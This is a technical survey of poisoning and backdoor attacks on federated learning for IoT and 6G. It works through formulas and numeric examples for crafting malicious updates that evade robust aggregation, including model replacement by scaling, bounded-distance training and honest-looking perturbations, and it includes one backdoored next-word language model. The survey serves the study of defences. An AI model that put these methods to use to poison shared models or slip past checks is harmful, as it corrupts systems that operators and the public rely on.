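# Backdoor and poisoning attacks on federated learning in 6G IoT networks

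## Federated learning on connected devices and the state of 6G

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays on many separate devices. Each device, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the change to the model, called an update. A server combines the updates into the next version of the shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google proposed the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) for phones, whose photos and typed text were too private or too large to collect. Researchers have since applied it to the Internet of Things (IoT), which consists of sensors, meters, cameras, vehicles, medical monitors and gateways that connect to a network, mostly without a person operating them.

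The server never receives the clients' data, so it cannot check what they trained on. An attacker who controls a client can return an update that lowers the model's overall accuracy, or one that plants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen. Engineers expect the next generation of mobile networks, 6G, to connect far more devices and to run more machine learning inside the network. No 6G network is in service yet, so research on these attacks relies on simulations, 5G standards and general work on federated learning.

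### One round of federated averaging

Training runs in rounds. The standard procedure, federated averaging, has four steps:

1. The server picks m clients at random from all K clients and sends each of them the current model, w(t).
2. Each selected client trains that model on its own data, usually in several passes, nudging the parameters in small steps that reduce the model's error.
3. Each client returns its update, the difference between the model it ended with and the model it received.
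4. The server adds the average of the updates to the current model.

When all clients hold equal amounts of data, the last step is

w(t+1) = w(t) + (1/m) × (sum of the m selected clients' updates).

If a model has a single parameter, equal to 1.0, and three selected clients send updates of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, the server averages the updates to get 0.2 and adds this to the parameter, which becomes 1.2. A real model has thousands or millions of parameters, and the server repeats the calculation for each one.

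McMahan and colleagues weight each client by its number of training examples. If the three clients held 100, 100 and 400 examples, the third would count for two thirds of the average and the parameter would move to 1.25 instead. The server cannot directly verify these counts because the examples stay on the devices.

Averaging the parameters of neural networks can easily produce a useless model. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks from different random starting values, and the average performed far worse than either network. When both networks started from the same values and trained on different data, the average performed better than either. This is why the server sends out one common model at the start of every round. Clients then make several passes over their local data to save communication. In the same paper, this approach reduced the number of rounds by a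 factor of 10 to 100 compared with having each client compute only one step per round.

Client sampling, the random choice in step 1, also saves effort, because adding more clients to a round brings diminishing returns, but it means that each device takes part rarely. In a fleet of 1,000 clients with 10 selected per round, a given client takes part in one round out of 100 on average, so the server collects little data on its behaviour. McMahan and colleagues pointed out that averaging does not require knowing who sent an update, so clients could report through an anonymising network such as Tor. This would help privacy but make it harder to trace a saboteur. They put "clients that never respond or send corrupted updates" outside the scope of their work.

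In this basic form, the server can inspect each update separately. It cannot do so under secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the updates, or under over-the-air aggregation, in which simultaneous radio signals add up before they reach the receiver.

### Servers at the network edge

The server can be at the edge of the network or in the cloud. An edge server is close to the devices, for instance at a base station, and responds quickly, but it reaches only the clients within its range. A cloud server can reach millions of clients, but over a slower and less predictable connection. *Client-Edge-Cloud Hierarchical Federated Learning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) combines the two in tiers. After every κ₁ steps of local training, each edge server averages its clients' models and sends the result back to them. After every κ₂ of these edge averages, or κ₁ ×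 κ₂ local steps, the cloud server averages the edge servers' models.

The simulation had 50 clients and 5 edge servers, and assumed that a message to the cloud takes ten times as long as one to the edge. The cloud averaged every 60 steps, while the interval between edge averages differed from run to run. On a set of handwritten digits, with data spread so that each edge server's clients together had all ten digits, training with cloud averaging alone took 385.9 seconds to reach 85% accuracy. Edge averaging every 6 steps cut this to 97.7 seconds. The energy each device used fell from 29.4 joules to a low of 10.1 with edge averaging every 15 steps, then rose with more frequent averaging because of the extra transmissions. With a much larger model, for small colour photographs, the fastest schedule more than halved the training time but nearly doubled the energy, which may be more than a battery-powered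 sensor can supply.

In deployed hierarchies, edge servers are likely to differ in their connections and in how many clients they serve, and a cloud server that waits for all of them can go no faster than the slowest. *HiFlash* (2023) therefore keeps fixed rounds between clients and edge servers but lets each edge server report to the cloud without waiting for the others. *Beyond Model Scale Limits* (2025) does not require every machine to run the same model, and gives edge and cloud servers larger models than the devices can hold. Plain averaging cannot combine models of different shapes, so such a system needs another way to transfer what the models have learned.

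Tiers also change what each server can inspect. In the simulation by Liu and colleagues, the cloud server receives 5 averaged models instead of 50 individual ones, so a bad update from one device reaches it already averaged with nine others.

### Data that differ from client to client

Data are independent and identically distributed (IID) when every example is drawn independently from the same distribution. Client data are non-IID when their distribution differs from one client to the next, as with one camera at a crossroads and another in a car park. Local training then changes each client's copy of the model differently, and the average of those copies may not work well for any client.

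Experimenters usually produce this condition artificially, by dividing a public dataset among simulated clients. *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (Hsu, Qi and Brown, 2019) introduced a way to control the skew. It draws each client's class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of shares that add up to one, with a concentration parameter, α. Clients all get the same mix of classes when α is very large, and examples of only one class each as α approaches zero. With 100 clients holding 500 photographs each, federated averaging fell to 30.1% accuracy in the most skewed settings, against 86.0% for central training. Adding momentum at the server, so that each step carries over part of the previous ones, raised accuracy in those settings to 76.9%. This suggests that much of the loss came from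 the way the server combined the updates and was not inherent in the data.

Papers define α in two ways. Hsu and colleagues multiply α by the overall class proportions, which for ten equal classes are 0.1 each. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) applies α to each class directly and describes 0.5 as severe. With ten equal classes and α = 0.5, two examples picked at random from one client share a class about 70% of the time under the first convention and about 25% under the second. If the clients were identical, the figure would be 10%. A claim that a defence "works at α = 0.5" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which convention the paper used.

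In tiered federated learning, data can be skewed between edge servers as well as between clients. Liu and colleagues gave each client data for a single digit and assigned ten clients to each edge server. Averaging less often in the cloud had almost no effect on training when each server's clients covered all ten digits, but slowed it when they covered only five. Devices near one base station share a location, weather and traffic, so the five-digit case seems closer to what an operator would encounter.

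Robalino-Díaz, Cabrera-Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Structural impact of non-IID heterogeneity on federated behavioral anomaly detection*, measured how differences between clients' data affect federated learning on data from connected devices, with no attacker present. They trained a simple classifier to tell normal from anomalous activity, using eight clients with industrial and general IoT records and two with records from medical devices and patient monitors. All ten clients took part in all 20 rounds. Recall, the share of real anomalies that the model detects, was 0.993 when they trained on the pooled data and 0.530 with federated averaging. Missed anomalies rose from 101 to 7,246. Recall fell most on the medical data, to 0.290, compared with 0.917 on the rest.

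This failure is less serious than it looks, because the federated model ranked traces by how suspicious they were as well as the central one did overall (both scored 0.995 out of 1 on the usual measure of ranking). Its scores had drifted downwards, so many anomalies fell below the fixed alarm threshold of 0.5. Rescaling the scores after training restored recall to 0.999. The medical records are also an odd test, since 95% of them are anomalies and a model can reach high recall by flagging nearly everything. Going by the published scores, the central model flagged roughly nine in ten of the normal medical traces, and the rescaled federated model nearly eight in ten. The paper's tables also disagree about how many traces individual clients hold, so its client-by-client figures deserve little weight.

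The instability from round to round matters more for the study of attacks. Recall was 0.993 after the fourth round, fell to 0.373 in the nineteenth and ended at 0.530. The size of the change in the shared model also fluctuated throughout. Every client was honest, so an operator who treated a sudden drop in performance or an unusually large change in the model as a sign of sabotage would have raised several false alarms in those 20 rounds.

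Specialised designs can be more robust. *Fed-DTCN*, a 2026 method for detecting previously unseen attacks on IoT devices, gives each client a private part of the model that adapts to that client, alongside the shared part. With α at 0.1, its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, stayed near 96%, while the performance of a conventional method dropped noticeably.

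### What sets IoT clients apart

McMahan and colleagues pictured the client as a smartphone with a fairly fast processor that would join training while plugged in and on free Wi-Fi. Many IoT devices lack both a fast processor and mains power. Under the radio conditions that Liu and colleagues assumed, sending their larger model once took 33 seconds and 16.5 joules, about 40 times the energy of one step of local training. The weakest sensors may not train at all, but a gateway that collects their readings can train for them. The gateway is then the client, and anyone who controls it controls the data from every sensor behind it.

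Devices also participate irregularly, because they sleep to save power, run out of battery or, in the case of vehicles, drive out of coverage. A device's availability is often related to the data it holds. For example, McMahan and colleagues noted that speakers of different kinds of English plug in their phones at different hours. Similarly, a vehicle that connects only in town will mostly contribute data from town driving. It is therefore normal for such clients to send the server an unusual update or none at all.

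A phone has an owner who looks at it daily, and it usually gets security updates for some years. A utility meter or roadside sensor can stay in service unattended for a decade or more, in a place where strangers can reach it, and its maker may stop issuing updates long before it is retired. Operators tend to install such devices in large identical batches, so a flaw that lets an attacker into one lets the attacker into the others, and it may stay open for as long as they are in use.

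### Where 6G stands

3GPP, a partnership of regional standards organisations, writes the specifications for mobile networks and issues them in numbered releases. Release 20 produces only study reports on 6G, and Release 21 will contain the first specifications. Mercer (2026), in *6G standards take shape while 5G investment continues*, relays the European Commission's account of the timetable, in which the functions freeze in December 2028 and the exact encoding of messages and interfaces in March 2029. Products follow later because equipment makers build to these specifications. According to the European Commission's *6G networks in Europe*, deployment could come by 2030. The equipment maker Ericsson also expects the first commercial systems in 2030, according to its *6G standardization timeline, key milestones, and RAN decisions*.

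Three of the planned features are relevant to federated learning. The first is training inside the network, where base stations and core functions would act as clients or servers. The 5G core already has provisions for federated learning, but the design of the 6G core is not settled. Tomás (2026) reported in *AI architecture remains unsettled as 6G core timeline compresses* that, in October 2026, 3GPP was still weighing whether to build AI into the existing network functions, give it a separate domain or adopt an architecture based on software agents. The choice will affect which machines combine updates and who can inspect them.

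Support for dense populations of cheap devices is further along. According to Ericsson, 5G still relies on the 4G solution for massive IoT, whereas 3GPP is designing 6G to support it from the start and has already agreed on radio bandwidths that keep devices low-cost. The third feature is sensing, the use of radio signals to detect objects and movement. It would give base stations a new kind of training data, drawn from surroundings that outsiders can alter. 3GPP has not yet defined how base stations will pass sensing data to the core network.

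Papers on federated learning with "6G" in their titles simulate 6G features. Their experiments typically divide a public dataset among simulated clients, often with a Dirichlet distribution, and calculate delays and energy use from an assumed radio channel. Liu and colleagues used a similar method in 2019 without calling it 6G. Such experiments can show how an attack or defence behaves under the stated assumptions, but not whether a 6G network will meet those assumptions. If the simulated network only delivers updates intact, the result is about federated learning in general.

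## What a poisoned update is

A poisoned update is one that an attacker has manipulated so that the shared model learns something its operator does not want. The attacker can corrupt the training data used to compute the update or change the numbers in the update itself. Either way, the server receives a list of numbers that looks ordinary, which is the main reason federated learning is hard to defend.

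### Poisoning, evasion and privacy attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks on machine learning by when attackers act and by what they want, control and know. This edition, from March 2025, is the latest final one. NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition in November, focused on attacks on AI agents and open for comment until 18 December.

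Poisoning takes place during training. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies training examples but leaves the training software alone, for example by relabeling the pictures on a roadside camera or shining a lamp at a light sensor every evening. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the model's parameters, which in federated learning means sending the server a false update. That update can be any list of numbers of the right length, whereas data poisoning can only produce updates that training could produce from some dataset. However, data poisoning needs much less access, since someone shining a lamp at a sensor doesn't have to break into the device.

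Poisoning attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack lowers the model's accuracy in general. Vassilev and colleagues class it as an attack on availability, because a model with low enough accuracy is about as useful as one that is offline. A targeted attack changes the model's output only on inputs the attacker chooses, for example by making a traffic model give wrong predictions for one junction. Papers on federated learning often count backdoors as targeted attacks, while NIST's taxonomy lists them separately.

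A "Byzantine client" is one that may send anything, through malice or fault. The term comes from distributed computing and has no entry in NIST's glossary. It is convenient for designers of defences because a rule that tolerates Byzantine clients works whatever the reason a client misbehaves.

In an evasion attack, the attacker waits until after training and alters an input so that the model misclassifies it, without changing the model. Researchers did this by putting black and white stickers on road signs. A backdoor also needs an altered input at run time, so a sticker on a sign could belong to either attack. One rough check is to test the sign on a comparable model that the attacker has not tampered with. If that model classifies the sign correctly, a backdoor is more likely but not certain, because stickers designed to fool one model do not always fool another.

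Privacy attacks extract information and need not change the model. The attacker may try to establish whether a certain record was in the training data, or to reconstruct the record. The distinction between privacy attacks and poisoning matters for defence because measures that protect privacy, such as secure aggregation, can also hide poisoned updates from the server.

Vassilev and colleagues say poisoning is difficult to mount outside the laboratory, but they list several real cases. Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within 24 hours of its release in 2016. Spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter, and someone fed variants of one ransomware family to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal until it misclassified that family. These were all data poisoning attacks, and none involved federated learning. But each system kept learning from outside input after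 its release, as a model trained on IoT devices usually would.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a thermometer breaks and reports zero degrees all summer. The gateway that collects its readings trains on them and returns an update that may do as much damage as a deliberately harmful one. NIST's taxonomy excludes failures without an adversary, so this is not poisoning. The gateway is still a Byzantine client, because the definition of that term includes faults. If a saboteur had packed the thermometer in ice, the readings and the update could have been the same, but this would be data poisoning.

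This is more worrying in industrial plants, which often retrain their attack detectors on recent operating data because equipment drifts over time. Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers who imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining, so that the detector later treats a real attack as normal. To an engineer looking at the training data, the false signals would appear to come from an ageing sensor.

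An honest device with rare data may send an unusual update, but it is neither poisoning the model nor Byzantine. If only one vehicle in a fleet drives on snow, its update may lie further from the others than a careful attacker's would, even though its data are true, its software works and it follows the procedure. A rule that discards outliers will tend to discard this vehicle's update, and the shared model will then perform worst on snow.

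The hardest case is a malicious update identical to an honest one. An attacker needs no special skill to produce one. For example, an attacker who controls a household meter can train it, with unmodified software, on invented readings that a real household could have had. The meter then sends exactly the update that an honest meter in that household would have sent, given the same random choices during training. The attacker could also copy an update intercepted from another device.

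A defence that examines only updates cannot distinguish an attacker's update from an identical one sent by an honest household. It must either accept both, which lets the attacker's contribution into the model, or reject both, which excludes the honest household. More computing power or a better statistical test cannot change this, because the updates contain no information about which meter is honest. Keeping a history of each client does not solve the problem either, since the attacker can invent a year of readings as easily as a day's.

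The limit also holds, in a weaker form, when the updates are merely similar. Let honest updates follow one probability distribution, P, and malicious updates another, Q. For any test that examines one update at a time,

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ TV(P, Q),

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of updates. If the distributions are the same, TV is zero, and a test that catches 30% of malicious updates also flags 30% of honest ones.

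An attacker whose updates followed the same distribution as honest ones would do no harm, because adding them would be like adding more honest clients. To do damage, the attacker has to favour some honest-looking updates over others. If ten compromised smart meters all copy the update of one unusual household, that household's data count eleven times. Each copy looks honest on its own, but a server that compares updates with one another can see the cluster of eleven. This comparison helps less on IoT networks than it might elsewhere, because honest devices form clusters too. A hundred meters of the same model under one base station may well send very similar updates on a cold morning.

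Khaddaj and colleagues, whose work Vassilev and colleagues cite in NIST's taxonomy, show that without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the data. Their result concerns a defender who can examine the training data. A server in federated learning has only the updates, so it is in a worse position.

### Untargeted attacks up to 2021

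In federated learning, the server sends every selected client the current model, so a compromised client knows the model's design and exact parameters. It doesn't have the other clients' data, and sometimes it doesn't know the server's rule for combining updates. Untargeted attacks became stronger as researchers found ways to work without this information.

A single parameter is enough to compare them. In this example, an attacker controls two of ten clients. The eight honest updates are −0.3, −0.2, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. Their average is 0.1 and their standard deviation, a measure of spread, is about 0.25. If the attacker's two clients had each sent 0.1, the parameter would have risen by 0.1.

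**Label flipping** is the simplest attack. The client trains normally on examples with wrong labels, so it minimises its error against false answers. Suppose this changes each malicious update from 0.1 to −0.1. The average of all ten updates falls to 0.06, so the model still improves, but more slowly. Vassilev and colleagues note that label flipping may need a large percentage of poisoned examples to reduce overall accuracy.

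**Random and reversed updates** do not come directly from training. Random noise has no consistent direction, so the contributions of several attackers partly cancel. Reversed updates are meant to move the model as far as possible against the direction of learning. Suppose the honest update is 0.1 and two clients in ten are malicious. If each malicious client reverses its honest update and multiplies it by ten, it sends −1, and the average becomes −0.12. This makes the model worse than it was before the round, but the malicious updates are easy to detect because −1 is far below anything an honest client sent.

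**Small coordinated shifts** avoid that giveaway. In *A Little Is Enough* (2019), Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg had every malicious client send, for each parameter,

μ − zσ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest updates. The attacker estimates both from what its own devices would honestly have sent. The aim is to make z as large as possible while enough honest updates lie even further out, so that these and the malicious ones together form a majority. With 50 clients, 12 of them malicious, a majority is 26 and the attacker needs 14 of the 38 honest updates beyond its own. If honest updates follow a bell curve, this gives z ≈ 0.34. With 24 malicious clients it needs only two honest ones, and z rises to about 1.43.

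With two attackers among ten clients, the formula gives a shift of zero, so this example uses z = 1 to show the effect. Each attacker sends about −0.15, which lowers the average from 0.1 to about 0.05. The attack removes about half of the round's progress, even though two honest clients sent lower values than the attackers did.

In a large model, a malicious update can shift the average while lying closer to the mean than honest updates do. Suppose a model has a million parameters that vary independently, each with standard deviation σ. An honest update typically lies about 1,000σ from the mean, because the small differences in each parameter add up (1,000 is the square root of a million). A malicious update that shifts every parameter by 0.34σ lies only 340σ away. It still shifts the average because its differences all point in the direction the attacker chose, whereas the honest clients'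 differences largely cancel.

**Updates optimised against a known rule** came next. Fang, Cao and colleagues, in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2020), assumed that the attacker knows how the server combines updates. Their attacker maximises

s · (w − w′),

where w is the model the server would have produced without the attack, w′ is the model it produces under attack, and s lists the direction, plus or minus, in which each parameter would have moved. In words, the attacker pushes every parameter backwards as far as the rule allows. Suppose the server discards any update more than 0.5 away from 0.1 and averages the rest. The attacker sends −0.4 twice, both updates pass and the average is exactly zero. Training has stopped.

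*Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) simplified the search. The attacker starts at the honest average, picks a harmful direction and makes the step in that direction, γ, as large as possible. If the attacker knows the server's rule, that rule limits γ. If not, the honest updates can set the limit. Under Min-Max, the malicious update may lie no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates lie from each other. Under Min-Sum, the sum of its squared distances to the honest updates may not exceed the same sum for the most isolated honest update. In the example, both versions give a malicious update of −0.3, identical to the lowest honest update, and the average falls to 0.02. This removes four fifths of the progress, even though the attacker doesn't know the server's rule.

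The damage also lasts. The average honest update shrinks as the model approaches its best value. If the attackers keep sending values 0.4 below the honest mean, they lower the overall average by 0.08 in every round, so the model stops changing while the honest updates still average 0.08. More rounds will not bring the model closer to its best value as long as the spread among honest clients stays wide enough to hide the attack.

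### Two attacks built from honest updates

More recent work builds poisoned updates from honest ones. *Good Gradients Poison Your Model* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, AAAI 2026) describes every defence as a boundary around the updates it trusts. A hard boundary excludes updates outside it, while softer ones give suspicious updates less weight. The paper's attack, BAPerturb, looks for updates near the boundary and changes them slightly.

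For hard boundaries, it chooses updates w₁ to w_m for its m clients by minimising the sum of

1 − cos(wᵢ, c) + γ‖wᵢ − c‖,

where c is the centre of the trusted region, estimated from what the server sent out in the previous round. The cosine measures how closely two updates agree in direction, and the last term measures the distance between them. Here γ only sets the weight of that term. The attacker wants agreement in direction and a short distance, but two constraints apply: the angle must stay below a set limit and the distance must be at least M. A second step then flips the signs of some parameters. The model's accuracy appears nowhere in this objective, so the harm has to come from the enforced distance and the sign flips, repeated over many rounds.

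In the experiments, the server picked 10% of the clients in each of 2,000 rounds. The handwritten digit and small colour photograph tasks each had 1,000 clients, and the clothing picture task had 3,400. The paper tests seven attacks against plain averaging and twelve defences. It uses "attack success rate" to mean the model's error rate. All three tasks have ten classes, so an error rate of 90% is no better than guessing.

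On the photographs, BAPerturb produced an error of 90% under seven of the thirteen rules. Two defences, FLAME and RoseAgg, kept the error to 17.9% and 19.9%. On the digits, the error under the geometric median defence was 88.3%, which the paper reports as 72 times the error without an attack. The attacks of Baruch and colleagues and of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr did not push the error on digits above 7% under any rule.

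Zhao and colleagues attribute the weakness of these older attacks to the low chance that the server selects a malicious client, but that can only be part of the reason. With the same number of clients and the same sampling, the attack from *A Little Is Enough* produced an error of 68% on the photographs under plain averaging and 83% under Multi-Krum, a rule that keeps only updates lying close to many others. The harder task and larger model seem to give an attacker more opportunity to do damage, so anyone who tests a defence only on handwritten digits is likely to overrate it.

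BAPerturb is newer than Min-Max but not always stronger. Against Multi-Krum on the photographs, BAPerturb caused an error of 45.6% and Min-Max caused 90%. The two defences that resisted BAPerturb did worse against other earlier attacks. FLAME's error rose to 76.5% under FedPerturb, and RoseAgg's rose to 43.6% under ByzMean. RoseAgg still had the lowest worst-case error of any rule on the photographs across all seven attacks.

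These results are good evidence that many published rules can fail badly, but they are poor evidence of how easily an attacker could cause such failures on a real network. The paper gives the attacker share only as below 50%, so it is unclear whether the attack needs 5% of the clients or 45%. The paper also reverses the meaning of its Dirichlet parameter, describing larger values as more skewed data when they produce less skew, so the real degree of skew is uncertain.

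Li, Zheng and colleagues, in *Data-Agnostic Model Poisoning against Federated Learning*, removed the need for training data. Their attacker is a device that listens to the radio channel and records the models other clients upload. Its objective is

maximise F(w′) subject to d(a, w′) ≤ d_T,

where F is the training loss, a is the malicious model, w′ is the global model after the attack, and d_T is the largest distance the attacker thinks the server will tolerate.

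In each round, the attacker measures how similar every pair of overheard models is. It feeds these similarities to a graph autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a graph of relationships and then rebuilds it. The attacker trains this network to rebuild the graph in a way that raises the loss. It then combines the altered relationships with features taken from the honest models to produce a malicious model made almost entirely of honest parts.

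With five devices, the global model's accuracy under attack stayed around 82% on digits, 81% on clothing and 25% on the photographs. Training without an attack reached 96%, but the paper does not name the dataset for that run, so the attack did not necessarily lower accuracy on the photographs by 71 points. In a separate comparison with 15 honest devices, the loss was about 12% on the photographs, 20% on digits and 37% on clothing.

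The distances are more revealing than the accuracy, because on all three datasets the malicious model was closer to the global model than the honest ones were. A server that discards the most distant models would have had to remove every honest model before the malicious one. A variant that used a more general autoencoder, which does not capture the relationships between clients, produced models that stood out clearly.

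Li and colleagues also varied how many honest devices the attacker could eavesdrop on. Eavesdropping on 25 devices instead of 3 lowered accuracy by a further 11% to 16%, depending on the dataset. With the number of attackers fixed at two, average accuracy recovered as the number of honest devices grew from 5 to 25.

These experiments all used support vector machines, classifiers far simpler than the neural networks in most federated systems, and a proportion of attackers that would be very large in a fleet of thousands. The attacker must also read other devices' uploads, which encryption is meant to prevent. The paper cites past breaks of encrypted connections, but a compromised edge server seems a likelier source of the uploads, because it needs its clients' models in readable form to average them.

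### The argument against relying on updates alone

The cases and attacks above suggest an argument in four steps:

1. An attacker can control enough clients to affect the shared model.
2. The server cannot see the data behind an update.
3. An update within the honest spread can still do harm.
4. So a rule that reads only updates must either admit some harm or exclude some honest devices.

The second premise holds by design, since federated learning is meant to keep data on the devices. The arithmetic and simulations support the third, although the harm varies greatly with the task. On handwritten digits it was often a few percentage points, which an operator might not notice.

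The first premise is the most open to doubt. Vassilev and colleagues report that untargeted model poisoning usually requires a large percentage of the clients, and that operators can usually detect the damage by monitoring accuracy. Monitoring is less reliable for IoT fleets, where a server may have no representative test data and where honest training can be unstable by itself, as Robalino-Díaz and colleagues found. But if no realistic attacker could compromise a large percentage of a fleet, the argument has little practical force, even if its logic is sound.

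To see how the conclusion follows, suppose the server in the ten-client example somehow knows the honest average, 0.1, and accepts only updates within a certain distance of it. The attackers know the limit and both send the lowest value that will pass. Without an attack, the average of the accepted updates would be 0.1 in every row.

| Largest distance accepted | Honest clients excluded | Average under attack |
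|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 of 8 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0 of 8 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 2 of 8 | 0.025 |
| 0.1 | 4 of 8 | 0.067 |
| 0 | 6 of 8 | 0.1 |

Tightening the limit from 0.5 to 0.4 removes part of the harm without excluding any honest clients, so a rule can be needlessly loose. Any further improvement excludes honest clients. Going from 0.4 to 0.3 is a particularly poor trade-off, since it excludes a quarter of them and recovers only 0.005 of the lost progress. Eliminating the harm entirely means excluding six of the eight honest clients.

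A real server is in a worse position than the table suggests, because it has to estimate the honest average from updates that include the attacker's. But it may also have other evidence, such as a small trusted dataset or proof of what software a device is running, and the argument does not apply to defences that use it. The excluded clients are also not a random sample. In the example, they had the most unusual updates on either side. In a fleet, they would tend to be devices like the vehicle that drives on snow, which have data the shared model cannot get elsewhere.

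## How a backdoor gets into the shared model

An operator who monitors accuracy may notice an untargeted attack, but a backdoor is harder to notice because it affects only inputs that contain a trigger. The trigger is a feature the attacker has chosen, such as a sticker on a road sign. A backdoor can also require far fewer compromised clients than an untargeted attack, and in some experiments one was enough.

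### Measuring a backdoor

Researchers evaluate a backdoor by the model's clean accuracy and the attack success rate. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's class, excluding inputs that already belong to that class.

Suppose an attacker wants a traffic-sign model to classify stop signs with a yellow sticker as priority signs. The model classifies 960 of 1,000 ordinary signs correctly, a clean accuracy of 96%, and it classifies 190 of 200 stickered stop signs as priority signs, an attack success rate of 95%. Both measures are needed to judge the attack, because a model that labels every sign "priority" has an attack success rate of 100%, but its operator would discard it after the first test.

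The success rate also needs to be compared with that of a model the attacker never influenced. If that model labels 20 of the 200 stickered signs "priority", the sticker causes some errors even without a backdoor, and the backdoor accounts for roughly 170 of the backdoored model's 190 errors. Some experimenters put the trigger on every test picture, including those of the target class. With ten equally common classes, a model without a backdoor can then have a success rate of about 10% because it labels the target-class pictures correctly.

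### Adversarial examples and ordinary mistakes

According to *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018), a backdoor moves the boundaries a model draws between classes, whereas an adversarial example, the altered input in an evasion attack, exploits the existing boundaries.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues concentrated on semantic backdoors, whose trigger is a feature of the scene itself. They did so because a backdoor triggered by altered pixels requires the attacker to interfere with training and then also alter the input, when altering the input alone might have been enough. In their example, an attacker wants cars to mistake a certain advertisement for a stop sign. With adversarial examples, the attacker would have to alter hundreds of billboards. A semantic backdoor would make every car with the shared model misread the advertisement without any change to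 the billboards.

Unlike an ordinary mistake, a backdoor is deliberate. The two are hard to tell apart when the trigger is rare, because a model that misclassifies an unusual aircraft may never have trained on one. The operator could retrain the model without a suspected client and see whether the error disappears, but it would also disappear if the client were honest and its data badly labelled.

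### Model replacement

The simplest way to plant a backdoor is to train on a mixture of ordinary and triggered examples, with the attacker's label on the triggered ones, and return the resulting update. In federated learning this works slowly, if at all, because the server divides the update by the number of clients in the round, and updates from honest clients in later rounds erase what remains.

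Bagdasaryan and colleagues overcame this with model replacement. Suppose the attacker controls one of the m clients in a round and has trained a backdoored model, b. The attacker wants the server's next model to be b. If a is the attacker's update and H is the sum of the honest updates, this requires

w(t) + (1/m) × (a + H) = b,

and solving for a gives

a = m × (b − w(t)) − H.

The attacker does not know H. But near convergence, when the shared model has almost stopped improving, honest clients mostly adjust it to the peculiarities of their own data. These adjustments point in different directions and largely cancel, so H is close to zero and

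a ≈ m × (b − w(t)).

The attacker therefore trains a backdoored model, takes its difference from the shared model and multiplies that difference by m.

Suppose a model has one parameter, equal to 1.0, and ten clients send updates in a round. The nine honest updates are 0.02, −0.03, 0.01, 0.04, −0.02, −0.01, 0.03, −0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.01. The attacker wants to replace the shared model with a backdoored one whose parameter is 1.04. An unscaled update of 0.04 would move the parameter to only 1.005. If the attacker multiplies its update by ten and sends 0.4, the average update is 0.041 and the parameter becomes 1.041. The method is less precise early in training. If all nine honest updates were 0.1, for example, the same malicious update would move the parameter to 1.13.

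The scaled update is conspicuous because its length grows by a factor of m. In this example, the backdoored model was no further from the shared model than the most distant honest one, but scaling made the malicious update ten times as long as any honest update. A server that measures the length of each update would find it. If the server weights clients by their number of examples, an attacker could reduce the scaling by claiming more examples than it has. If nine honest clients report 100 examples each and the attacker claims 900, the malicious update gets half the total weight and needs a factor of only 2.

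The factor by which the attacker multiplies its update also depends on how far the server moves the model in each round. In one of the original experiments, the server moved the model a tenth of the way towards the average of ten clients' models, so the attacker multiplied its update by 100. An attacker who does not know the right factor can raise it each round and test whether the backdoor has appeared.

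### The original experiments

In the 2018 image experiment, Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried to make the model label three kinds of cars as birds: green cars, cars with racing stripes, and cars in front of a striped wall. The model was trained on small colour photographs by 100 clients, 10 of them in each round. After one malicious client sent a single scaled update, the model labelled almost all such test pictures as birds, with no loss of accuracy on clean images. Poisoned data without scaling failed to plant the backdoor in a single round. The test was narrow because, for each trigger, it used 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of just three photographs.

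In a second experiment, about 80,000 clients, each holding one Reddit user's posts, trained a model to suggest the next word. The attacker chose the opening of a sentence and the word that should follow, such as "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is". With 8 malicious clients, or 0.01% of the total, the backdoor worked 50% of the time on average over 100 rounds. Data poisoning alone needed far more malicious clients for a similar effect. The paper gives the number as 400 in its introduction but as 2.5% of clients, or about 2,000, in its results. One scaled update could also plant ten such backdoors at once, each working at least 90% of the time immediately afterwards.

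These results support the premise that an attacker can control enough clients to affect the shared model. Untargeted attacks usually need a large share of the fleet, which made the premise doubtful for them, but almost anyone could obtain one or eight devices. The results do not show that a harmful update can lie within the spread of honest updates, because the scaled updates were far outside it.

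Scaling has not always worked as well. In *Curse or Redemption?* (2021), multiplying malicious updates by 5 or 10 raised the attack success rate only slightly and lowered the model's accuracy. Timing matters too, because large honest updates early in training quickly overwrite a backdoor. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) describes an attack in which malicious clients first speed up training by sending helpful updates, then plant the backdoor once honest updates have become small.

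### Training within a distance limit

An attacker can avoid conspicuous updates by making a short distance part of the training goal. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had the malicious client minimise

α × (classification error) + (1 − α) × (anomaly score),

where the anomaly score imitates whatever test the server applies, and α sets the balance between the two aims. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) uses a fixed limit instead. If the server tolerates updates up to length M and the attacker will multiply by β, the backdoored model must stay within M/β of the shared one.

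A standard way to respect such a limit is projected gradient descent. The attacker trains as usual but periodically checks the distance from the shared model. If the local model, v, has moved further than the limit, δ, the attacker pulls it back along a straight line to

w + δ × (v − w) / ‖v − w‖,

and continues from there. The result is a model that performs the backdoor task as well as any the attacker can find within the limit.

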